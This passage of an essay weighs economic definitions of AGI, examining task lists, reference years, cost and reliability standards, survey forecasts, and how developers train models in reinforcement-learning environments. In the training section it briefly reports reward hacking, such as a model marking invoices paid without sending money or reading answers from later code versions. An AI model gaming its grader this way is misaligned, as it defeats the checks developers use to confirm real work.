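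In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) set out the most defensible version of the economic definition he could think of. Under this version, AGI would do a large majority, say 90%, of economically important tasks, except those that involve handling physical things. It would need little instruction and would match an average professional on quality, speed and cost. He considers even this "irredeemably broken". Machines have already taken over the work of monks who copied manuscripts, typesetters who laid out pages, and people who checked spelling for a living. He says the definition, taken literally, implies that civilisation has already reached AGI several times.

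*AGI Defined*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, applies the same thought to engines. In the early 1900s, when agriculture made up 70% of the world's work, OpenAI's definition would have described the internal combustion engine. The joke is slightly unfair, because the charter requires systems to be "highly autonomous". Engines pulled ploughs, but farmers still drove the tractors and decided when to sow.

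The objection also applies to a more capable machine. Suppose a machine can do all farm work in a country where farming takes 70% of the hours that people work. It covers 70% of the list. Fifty years later, most farm workers have moved to other jobs, and the farms that still use people account for only 5% of hours worked. The machine can still do all farm work, but this is now only 5% of the list, so it no longer meets the definition even though its abilities haven't changed.

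Falling prices can also make the share of valuable work that AI can do look smaller, even if nobody changes jobs. Suppose an economy spends $100 on all its work, including $70 on tasks that AI can do. AI then makes those tasks 90% cheaper, and customers buy the same amount as before. The tasks now cost $7 and everything else still costs $30, so the tasks' share of spending falls from 70% to about 19% (7 out of 37). To keep the share at 70%, customers would have to buy ten times as much of that work.

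Conversely, a system that does well on the list for 2025 would do badly on the list for 1025, because the list depends on existing technology. Togelius imagines taking a language model, a computer and a big battery back to the distant past. The model could not milk cows or bring in the harvest, and a poor farming economy could support only a few advisers.

In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, ParrotRobot (2025) accepts the problem but thinks the charter has a natural reading that avoids it. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, yet it would make no sense to say farm machines now do most valuable work. ParrotRobot would therefore apply the test after the economy has adjusted. AGI exists if AI can still do more than half of the valuable work, with more than half of GDP going to AI and much less than half to labour.

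Another user, robo, replied that this would hide how much a technology had achieved. Someone in 1800 who learned that mechanised farming and top hats each make up a tiny share of the modern economy might conclude that neither would matter much. Robo also worried about a world where AI does all remote work for almost nothing and people can earn money only from manual work. ParrotRobot answered that people in that world would not say they had AGI, since AI still couldn't do most of what they saw each other do.

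Robo measures how much of the old work machines have taken over, while ParrotRobot measures how much work people still have left to do. ParrotRobot's answer is more useful for forecasting unemployment, but nobody can calculate it until the adjustment is over, which may take decades.

### Fixing a reference year

The standard reply to Togelius is to freeze the list at a particular year, so that a system has to do the tasks people did in that year, with the weights those tasks had then. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses 2025 in its surveys. Under a frozen list, the farm machine's share stays at 70%, and tasks whose price later fell keep their original weight.

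Keeping the task weights fixed also captures the size of the change that robo cared about. Davidson puts world output at about $100 trillion a year, roughly half of which pays for human labour, so AI that automated 20% of that labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year. He expects the automated tasks to make up a smaller share of GDP afterwards, but the gain in total output would remain.

Togelius objects that AGI defined by the tasks of January 2025 "will mean something else next year". That would be true if everyone updated the year each January, but the parties to a contract can keep 2025 for as long as the contract runs, just as statisticians keep a base year for a price index. His stronger objection is that if AGI must also do every task that becomes valuable later, nobody could ever confirm that it had arrived, because nobody knows what those tasks will be.

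If the list of tasks is fixed to a reference year, a system may meet the definition while people still do most of the work of the day. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) offers a model of how this could happen. It treats production as a set of tasks divided between labour and machines. Automation takes existing tasks away from labour (the displacement effect), while the invention of new tasks in which people have the advantage gives work back (the reinstatement effect).

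Suppose the list for 2025 has 100 tasks of equal weight, and AI learns to do 90 of them. Meanwhile, 100 new tasks have appeared that only people can do. AI has met a 90% threshold on the 2025 list, but it can do only 90 of the 200 tasks that now exist, or 45%, and people do the other 55%.

New tasks may not keep pace with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment in the United States grew more slowly in the three decades before their study because automation displaced workers faster, new tasks created less work for people, and productivity grew more slowly. Togelius notes that unemployment has stayed more or less constant over the long run. Both findings concern machines that could not learn a new trade. A tractor could not do the office jobs that farm workers moved into, but an AI system that learns quickly might do many new tasks as soon as they appear. The historical pattern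 is therefore weak evidence about how much work AGI would leave for people.

Another approach is to look for units of work that never change. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) assumes that all human work breaks down into unchanging elementary tasks of varying complexity, so new jobs only recombine existing tasks. It also assumes that machines can do increasingly complex tasks. If there is a most complex task, machines that keep improving will eventually be able to do it, but if complexity has no upper limit, some tasks will always remain for people. These assumptions are useful for modelling wages, but a contract needs a list of the elementary tasks, and none exists. The closest may be the 41 general work activities into which O*NET groups its tasks, such as "getting information", but these are too vague to test.

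### Whether physical work counts

Leaving out physical work removes more than half of the economy from the list. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified every American occupation and found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, which they see as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*. These jobs pay better than average and account for 46% of wages. Both figures are well above Karpathy's guess of 10% to 20% of the economy, but an AI system that did 90% of these jobs, measured by pay, would still cover only about 41% of all wages.

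These shares measure jobs and wages, not output. In a column for CEPR, the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Dingel and Neiman warn that jobs people can do at home and other jobs probably depend on each other. For example, an architect's drawings are worth little without builders. Dingel and Neiman also applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that people in poorer economies can do a smaller share of jobs at home, so a digital-only definition covers less of the work there.

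The argument for leaving out physical work is mostly practical, because robots lag behind software. In a podcast clip on CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, Patel says that the ultimate definition is a system that can do about 98% of jobs as well, as fast and as cheaply as a human. For near-term debates he prefers 95% of white-collar work, because there is a long tail of physical tasks that robots can't yet do. Including physical work also makes the date of AGI depend on how fast factories can build robots, which has little to do with how intelligent the software is.

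But the body and the software are hard to separate. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* notes that much of the difficulty in automating physical work comes from the computation it requires. Perception and movement come easily to people but are very hard for machines, which is known as Moravec's paradox. If a robot cannot make a bed because its software cannot locate the sheet, the failure is at least partly one of intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* adds that whether to include such tasks depends on assumptions about which work is valuable. The practical argument is still a good reason to give separate dates for digital and physical work.

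Anyone who excludes physical work has to say where it begins, and researchers have drawn the line in several places. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) used GPT-4o to select occupations that mainly involve a computer, then keep only the tasks within them that people can do on one. This left 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. A manual check showed that the filter had sometimes excluded nurses and teachers, whose work AI is widely expected to affect. *Working with AI* sorts individual tasks by whether they require touching or moving people or objects, and two human annotators checked the labels. Davidson counts any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, including a plumber's visual judgement.

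Nursing shows how much these approaches differ. A filter by occupation may exclude the whole job. A filter by task includes writing up a patient's notes but not turning the patient over in bed. Davidson's version also includes noticing from the patient's face that something is wrong. His version is the most faithful to the idea of cognitive work, but sorting by task is more practical, because a nurse's judgement is hard to test or price when nobody hires it separately from the nurse's other work.

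### Work that has to be done by a human

Some tasks require the worker to be human. Under the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts (2014) reproduces, respondents are to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. Without an exception like this, machines could never meet a definition that requires every task, however capable they became. AI Impacts similarly argues that a definition shouldn't depend on whether a few diners insist on a human waiter, because that makes little difference.

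The survey's wording excludes only the "aspects" of an occupation that require being human. A court may not accept a machine as a juror, but a machine could still weigh the evidence, well or badly, so that task counts. Excluding whole occupations would remove more tasks than necessary.

The exception could also grow to cover so many jobs that the definition would mean little. Priests and professional footballers are easy cases, since a machine that scored more goals would not be a better footballer. Therapists, teachers and care workers are harder, because only some of their clients care whether the help comes from a human. Preferences also change, as they did when people who once wanted a bank clerk started using cash machines. A company that wanted to claim AGI early could argue that every job its systems do badly is one where customers prefer people. The best protection is to agree on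 the exceptions in advance and limit how much of the economy they can cover.

### Recommended wording

The clauses below would suit a contract or forecast that uses 2025 as its reference year. Each has a cost.

- "The tasks are those listed in O*NET release 30.1, together with the asking, checking and handing over that each involves." This leaves out unpaid work and jobs that exist only outside the United States. The second half brings back some unwritten duties but makes testing slower.
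- "Each task counts by the hours people in the United States spent on it in 2025, multiplied by the median hourly wage of the occupation." Low-paid work counts for less, and the parties have to agree on whose estimate of hours to use. A forecast about jobs should drop the wage.
- "The system must be able to do tasks carrying at least 90% of the total weight." The last tenth may include a task that every employer needs, so many occupations could still require people.
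- "The tasks and weights stay fixed, whatever happens to jobs or prices later." People may still do most of the work when the system qualifies. A party who minds could also require the system to do half of the work on the latest list, at the risk of a long wait for that list to catch up.
- "Physical tasks count." This will probably put the date back, perhaps by many years. The alternative is "Tasks that require touching or moving people or objects do not count", which gives up more than half of all wages if Dingel and Neiman's figures are a fair guide. The text should then speak of "AGI for non-physical work".
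- "For the occupations in Annex A, which together make up no more than 5% of pay, the system need not be human or be accepted as one, but it must do the rest of the work." The parties will have to argue about care workers before they sign, and customers' tastes may have changed by the time anyone relies on the annex.

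## Setting the standard, and how the wording moves forecasts

A list of tasks leaves open how well a machine has to do them. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts about as well as a typical paralegal, getting nine out of ten right, but costs twice as much and needs a lawyer to check the result. Whether it has "outperformed" the paralegal depends on which humans it has to beat, on what share of the tasks, at what cost, how reliably, and with how much help. Forecasters have had to choose their own answers, and similar-sounding definitions have led to expected dates decades apart.

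### Six definitions that forecasters use

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, asking them about human-level machines in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives both wordings. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts even if nobody has bought it.

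The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists. It also surveys superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

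- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- Its inference cost, the cost of running the trained model, is at most five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same post describes the question differently, as the first year in which a commercial system "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This wording raises the standard from a strong professional to the best one, but drops the cost limit and the requirement to succeed in every occupation. The two-part wording is more precise and appears beside the results, so it is probably what the panelists answered and is the better version to quote when citing the forecast.

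Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, asks two questions about general AI, neither of which mentions jobs or wages. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. For the "first general AI system", it has to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a model car from instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems.

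The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses a narrower milestone called the "automated coder". Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Definition | Whom to beat | How much work | Cost limit | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | "Human workers" | Every task | Below the human cost | None |
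| FAOL | "Human workers" | Every occupation | Below the human cost | None |
| LEAP panel's AGI | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the human cost | Not stated |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Fixed pass marks | Four tests | None | Not stated |
| Metaculus, first general | Fixed pass marks | Four tests, one of them for a robot | None | Not stated |
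| Automated coder | One company's software engineers as a group | Coding | Whatever the company will pay | Allowed |

### Which humans to beat

The phrase "human workers" in HLMI and FAOL could mean typical workers or the best ones. In an occupation with 100,000 members, about 50,000 people would outperform a machine that matches the median worker, 10,000 would outperform one that matches the 90th percentile, and none would outperform one that matches the best. Employers would still have a reason to keep the 10,000 people above the 90th percentile, particularly in work such as surgery or trial law, where clients pay heavily for the best.

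The 90th percentile can mean two things. A tester could compare the machine with a professional who is better overall than 90% of colleagues but will be ordinary at some parts of the job. Or the tester could take the 90th-percentile result on each task separately, which creates an imaginary worker who is excellent at everything. If a job had ten tasks and skill at one were unrelated to skill at another, only about one professional in 110 million would reach the 90th percentile on at least nine of them. Real skills tend to go together, so more people would reach that level, but never more than about 11%. The panel's wording refers to an employee, which suggests a real person, but anyone writing a contract should state this explicitly.

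A common complaint about strict standards is that most people would fail them. By definition, nine in ten professionals fall below the 90th percentile in their own job, and nobody would reach it in every office occupation. It seems odd to say that a machine more capable than almost every human hasn't reached human level.

The usual reply is that an economic definition compares the machine with a workforce. Employers hire specialists, so a law firm deciding whether to replace its tax lawyers doesn't care how well the average citizen knows tax law. This answers the complaint about breadth, but it is a weaker defense of the percentile. Firms also employ tax lawyers who are below the median for their profession, so a machine could start replacing people well before it reached the 90th percentile.

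The median worker in each occupation is therefore the better standard for forecasting wages. The 90th percentile is better for predicting when employers will have almost no quality-based reason to hire people, and it also makes a claim of AGI harder to dispute. If the aim is to decide whether a machine is as intelligent as a person, the complaint is valid, and a test of mental abilities would be better than either standard.

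### On what share of the tasks

A system can do 90% of the tasks in every occupation without fully automating any occupation. If each occupation has 20 tasks, for example, the system can do 18 of them and leave two that need a person.

The occupation would survive, but we can infer little from that about how many people would keep their jobs. Suppose a firm has ten accountants and each task takes the same amount of time. If the two remaining tasks can wait until the end of the day, one accountant could do them for the whole firm, and the firm could lay off the other nine. If the tasks come up unpredictably during other work, as calming an angry client on the telephone does, the firm may have to keep several.

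The word "every" in the panel's definition may matter more than the 90% threshold. Suppose a system can do 99% of the tasks in 299 of 300 mainly non-physical occupations but only 85% in the last, perhaps because air traffic controllers face emergencies that it handles badly. It would fail the panel's definition, though hardly anyone looking at the economy would notice the missing occupation. Writing "in at least 95% of occupations" would avoid this, but a system could then qualify while falling short in a few important jobs.

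High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do "every task", so a single task they can't yet do could delay it for decades. Researchers' survey answers suggest that many of them don't read the phrase so literally.

### At what cost

Suppose an hour's work costs $40 when a person does it and $100 when an AI system does it equally well. The system is within the panel's limit of $200 but does not qualify as HLMI, which requires it to be cheaper than the person. Few employers would switch at that price unless they needed the work done at night or very quickly.

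The panel's limit therefore tests whether the technology works more than whether anyone would buy it. A forecaster might prefer it because running costs can fall quickly once a system exists. If costs halved every year, a system at five times the human cost would match the human cost in about 2.3 years. If they halved every three years, it would take about seven. Both delays are much too short to explain gaps of several decades between forecasts.

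Which costs are counted may matter just as much. The panel's definition mentions only inference, which leaves out the cost of people checking the output. Suppose an analyst earning $40 an hour takes an hour to write a report, and a machine drafts one for $10. If a manager earning $60 an hour then needs 45 extra minutes to find the machine's mistakes, the machine's report costs $55. The inference cost is a quarter of the analyst's pay, but the employer spends $15 more on each report than it would with the analyst. Only the extra checking time should count, because managers read analysts' reports too.

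Failed attempts also cost money. A system that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average per success, which doubles the cost of each success even when spotting the failures is free. A contract could avoid most of these problems by setting the limit on "the cost of each result that a competent employer would accept, including failed attempts and extra checking".

### How reliably

None of the three definitions that cover paid work in general states an acceptable failure rate. HLMI and FAOL require machines to do the work "better", and the panel's AGI has to "outperform" professionals. These words presumably cover reliability, but they leave unclear whether a machine that does brilliant work nine times out of ten and fails disastrously once is better than a person whose work is always adequate.

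Small failure rates add up in long jobs. If a job has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole job correctly only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To do so 98% of the time, it needs to get each step right 99.9% of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them. If the system noticed and fixed half its own mistakes, its success rate per step would rise to 99% and it would finish 82% of the jobs, so recovering from errors can be worth as much as avoiding them.

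METR's measurements show how much the required reliability matters. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. Neither figure measures how long the model itself can run.

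METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortened the horizon by a factor of at least five. The exact factor is uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

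That gap may not delay a forecast by much. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about ten months. But 80% is a low standard for most jobs. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes would correspond to a 98% horizon of about 17 minutes. The real figure is probably lower, because under the same assumption the 50% horizon would be only about three times as long as the 80% horizon, and METR found it was at least five times as long.

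METR's tasks are also all in software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

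Those rates are for work of "minimally sufficient quality", which is far below the level of a 90th-percentile professional. Even 97% might not satisfy an employer, because a worker with that success rate would complete 20 tasks in a row only about 54% of the time. People make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with the failure rate of the workers the machine would replace. That comparison should count losing a client as worse than misspelling a name.

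The AI Futures Project forecast its automated coder roughly by picking a time horizon and projecting when AI would reach it, but became dissatisfied with this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend in time horizons will speed up as models get more computing power, and this can change the forecast dramatically. The project has therefore looked for other measures, including how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies.

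### With how much human help

A strict reading of "unaided" in HLMI and FAOL rules out any human help, but someone has to tell the machine what to do, just as someone has to brief a human contractor. A workable rule would allow the system the instructions and answers to questions that a new employee would normally get, and count anything more as help.

The panel's definition doesn't mention human help, so a company could test a machine and its human supervisor together and credit only the machine. One way to prevent this is to measure how many minutes of human attention each hour of replaced work requires. If a lawyer spends 6 minutes on each hour of drafting that the machine takes over, one lawyer can keep up with the work of ten, but at 40 minutes the firm saves only a third of the time.

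An automated coder can still depend on people. Suppose a company's engineers and AI systems together build 100 features a month. Without AI the engineers would build 40, and without the engineers the AI systems would build 50. The company would rather lose the engineers, so its AI meets the definition, but firing them would halve its output. The definition compares two losses and doesn't require that either one be small. It is reasonable for forecasting how AI might speed up AI research, but the date when AI meets it shouldn't be taken as the date when software engineers lose their jobs.

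### Why HLMI and FAOL got such different dates

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It randomly assigned them questions about either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, 1,714 responses) or full automation of labor (FAOL, 774 responses). The combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116.

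Grace and colleagues obtained these dates by asking each person for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Press reports often call 2047 the median researcher's guess, which is only approximately right. The same averages gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, so the gap between the two is much smaller at 10% than at 50%.

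A gap of almost 70 years is hard to justify from the definitions. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an occupation consists of tasks, they can do every occupation. FAOL might be slightly easier to reach, because it requires only that someone could build the machines. Yet in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for FAOL was more than 60 years later than the forecast for HLMI.

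Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters. This could explain some of the gap, but respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption for it to explain 70 years.

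People answering about FAOL also had to think about particular jobs first. The survey asked them when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. It is easier to imagine machines doing "every task" in the abstract than to imagine one comforting a frightened patient before an operation. This seems the most plausible explanation, and AI Impacts could test it by asking some people about HLMI after the same list of jobs.

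Another possibility is that people think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. The survey's answers count somewhat against this. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), medical practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, sports and media (39). No manual trade was among the top five categories, so respondents don't seem to have been thinking mainly about manual trades, though researchers may just have thought their own work unusually hard to automate.

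Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone. Or they may have thought of a "task" as short and self-contained, and left out the coordination and responsibility that turn a set of tasks into a job. Either reading would push FAOL later, but readers could not detect it from the published dates.

The form of the question also changed the answers, even with the same definition. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and estimated the years by which HLMI would be that likely. The other half received fixed years and estimated the probability of HLMI by each one. The first group predicted a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, and the second in 34 years. Grace and colleagues didn't know which method was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The published forecast of 2047 therefore depends partly on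 that weighting.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042 and the date for FAOL from 2116 to 2098. The gap between the two dates narrowed to 56 years but still has no clear explanation. The analysis covered 1,580 people, and about 10% of those invited replied.

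When these results came out, the answers were 21 months old and predated the models released in 2025 and 2026. The survey probably also underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, because it drew its names from venues where those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of a possible bias in the other direction, since people who choose to work in AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

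People can make AGI sound close by quoting the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or distant by quoting the one for full automation of labour (FAOL). AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the HLMI dates have had far more attention, and proposes combining the two sets of answers into a single estimate. That would make selective quotation harder. But if the two groups of respondents understood their questions differently, the combined date would average answers about different events, so it is safer to quote both dates with their definitions.

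### What the panel's 2050 means

LEAP asked its question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, in most panelists' view, AGI as the panel defines it will exist before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People who quote 2050 as the date with even odds leave out the condition attached to it. The experts put the chance of that condition being met at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until around 2057 or 2058. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians from separate answers.

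The question will also resolve by opinion, with no test required. Forecasters estimate the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a qualifying system will exist by some date but sees only a two-thirds chance that most panelists would then agree that it does. That forecaster should answer 60%. Panelists could also make the opposite error, by voting that an impressive product is AGI without checking it against every occupation.

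Critics raised a related objection to an earlier LEAP question in November 2025. That question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argued that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left no option for people who expected little progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected that the institute had reported the answers as if they were probabilities of rapid progress.

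The difference is large. If every panelist were certain that exactly 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid", each would answer 23%, despite knowing that most would choose something else. The institute accepted the point about reporting, and according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, its report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The 2026 question avoids that mistake by asking for the probability of a definite event, a majority verdict, though it is still a forecast of what experts will think. The best defence of relying on experts is that somebody has to judge, and no existing set of tests covers every office occupation. Metaculus can settle its questions with named tests, but a system could pass them all and still be unable to keep accounts. A vote by informed people can reasonably settle a forecast, but it would be a poor way to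 settle a contract, because the losing side will want evidence it can examine.

One early result gives some reason to think the panel's dates are too late. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is weak evidence about AGI, though, because the time horizons cover only software tasks.

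### Reading the dates together

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus forecasts were 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The table lists these alongside the survey dates.

| Question | Who answered | When | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | About 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | About 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | October 2032 |
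| HLMI | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| LEAP panel's AGI | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP panel's AGI | Experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| FAOL | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 |

Some researchers think AGI has already arrived, if it is defined loosely enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said such a system exists, and another 44% expected one within five years. The definition doesn't specify which tasks the system must do, how much it can cost, or how often it can fail. The sample is also small,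 so the 22% represents only about 23 people.

The dates fall roughly in the order one would expect from the definitions. Metaculus's requires only a few tests and has the earliest dates, while FAOL covers every occupation and has the latest. But the groups who answered also differ. Metaculus users forecast as a hobby, the researchers answered before they had seen the models of 2025, and the LEAP experts include economists, who may expect technology to spread slowly. Some of the 18 years between Metaculus's 2032 and the panel's 2050 must come from who answered and when, but it isn't known how much.

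The comparison between HLMI and FAOL is much better evidence about wording, because each researcher received one of the two questions at random. But it measures the combined effect of the definition, instructions and preceding questions. To isolate the effect of one setting, a survey would have to change only that setting, for example by asking a random half of a panel about the median worker and the other half about the 90th-percentile worker.

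## Deciding whether training for each task is allowed

A company that says its AI "can do any office job" may mean that the system could start on Monday, or that engineers could have it ready by next spring. The claim has at least three readings:

- Ready now: one existing system does all the jobs today, without further training.
- Trainable: a developer could train a system for any of the jobs at reasonable cost.
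- Pooled: several specialised systems cover all the jobs between them.

Suppose a company has a general model that does six out of ten office jobs well. It also sells three specialised models, for tax returns, insurance claims and airline schedules, each of which does one more. Nobody has built a model for the tenth job, patent searching, but the company could train one in three months for $2 million. The company covers six jobs on the ready-now reading, nine on the pooled reading and, if $2 million is a reasonable cost, ten on the trainable reading. If AGI means doing 90% of the jobs, the company has reached it on the pooled and trainable readings but is well short on the ready-now reading.

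Forecasters' definitions differ on this point. The LEAP panel asks about "a commercially available system", which suggests the ready-now reading. The survey question on full automation of labour is only about whether someone could build the machines, so it fits the trainable reading. OpenAI's charter allows pooling.

A customer may not be able to tell a pool of specialised models from a single system, since a company can put several models behind one chat window and have software pass each request to the right one. Most employers wouldn't care about the difference, but it matters when none of the models was built for a job, or when a job needs two specialisms at once. The trainable reading is harder to pin down, because almost any claim is true if the developer may spend enough on training.

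### How developers train a model for new work

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI, a research institute, about how this training works. Suppose a developer wants a model to pay suppliers' invoices using a firm's accounting software.

1. The developer chooses tasks that the model sometimes gets right. A model that always fails has no successes to learn from, and one that always succeeds has nothing left to learn. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.
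2. Engineers build a training environment, a simulated workplace in which the model can practise. Here it would be a copy of the accounting software with invented suppliers and bank balances. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks.
3. Someone writes the scoring rule, or "grader". A short program can check that the right supplier received the right amount. For a letter to the supplier, another language model might mark the result against a checklist.
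4. The model practises by reinforcement learning. It attempts each task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the successful approaches more likely.
5. Engineers look for cheated scores, known as "reward hacking". The model might learn to mark every invoice as paid without sending any money. In coding tasks, models have found answers by looking at later versions of the same code. Engineers then repair the environment or the grader and train again, often many times.

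Karpathy described the fourth step to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw". The model may work for a long time and receive a single score at the end. If the attempt succeeded, training reinforces everything the model did, including the wrong turns, whereas a person would think about which parts had gone well. Karpathy added that the earlier methods were much worse.

Writing the grader is hard when nobody can easily check the result. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, the head of Anthropic said he was almost certain that AI would master such work too, though he had a little doubt about tasks like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

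Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also sees a shortage of data. The internet has the code that programmers write, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. A model has read a great deal about negotiating but few complete records of negotiations, and Reed doubts that simulations can supply the missing records.

### What the training costs

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimated the computing cost of training on a task in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). The estimate assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at the task and produces 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in each. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480. If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400.

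They concluded that AI companies should not try to save money on the tasks themselves, and predicted that the companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each. Mechanize has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The $15 was the price customers paid for output from the model Grok 4, so a developer with idle chips would pay less. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported prices below the predicted few thousand dollars per task.

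SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported that copies of software cost more than individual tasks and that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites. At the other extreme, *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a project called AutoEnv in which language models wrote the environments.

| Item | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Environment written by a language model | About $4 | *The Training Grounds* |
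| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Computing for one task, used in five training runs | $2,400 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Anthropic's possible spending on environments over one year | More than $1 billion | The Information, cited by Barber and Denain |

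The last figure comes from a September 2025 report of what Anthropic had discussed, not from its accounts.

The number of environments is a poor guide to how much work they cover. Centre for Software Excellence's *MindForge* lists one automated project, SWE-Universe, with about a million coding environments. Coding environments suit mass production because many programs come with tests that can serve as graders. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers of office software environments make buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

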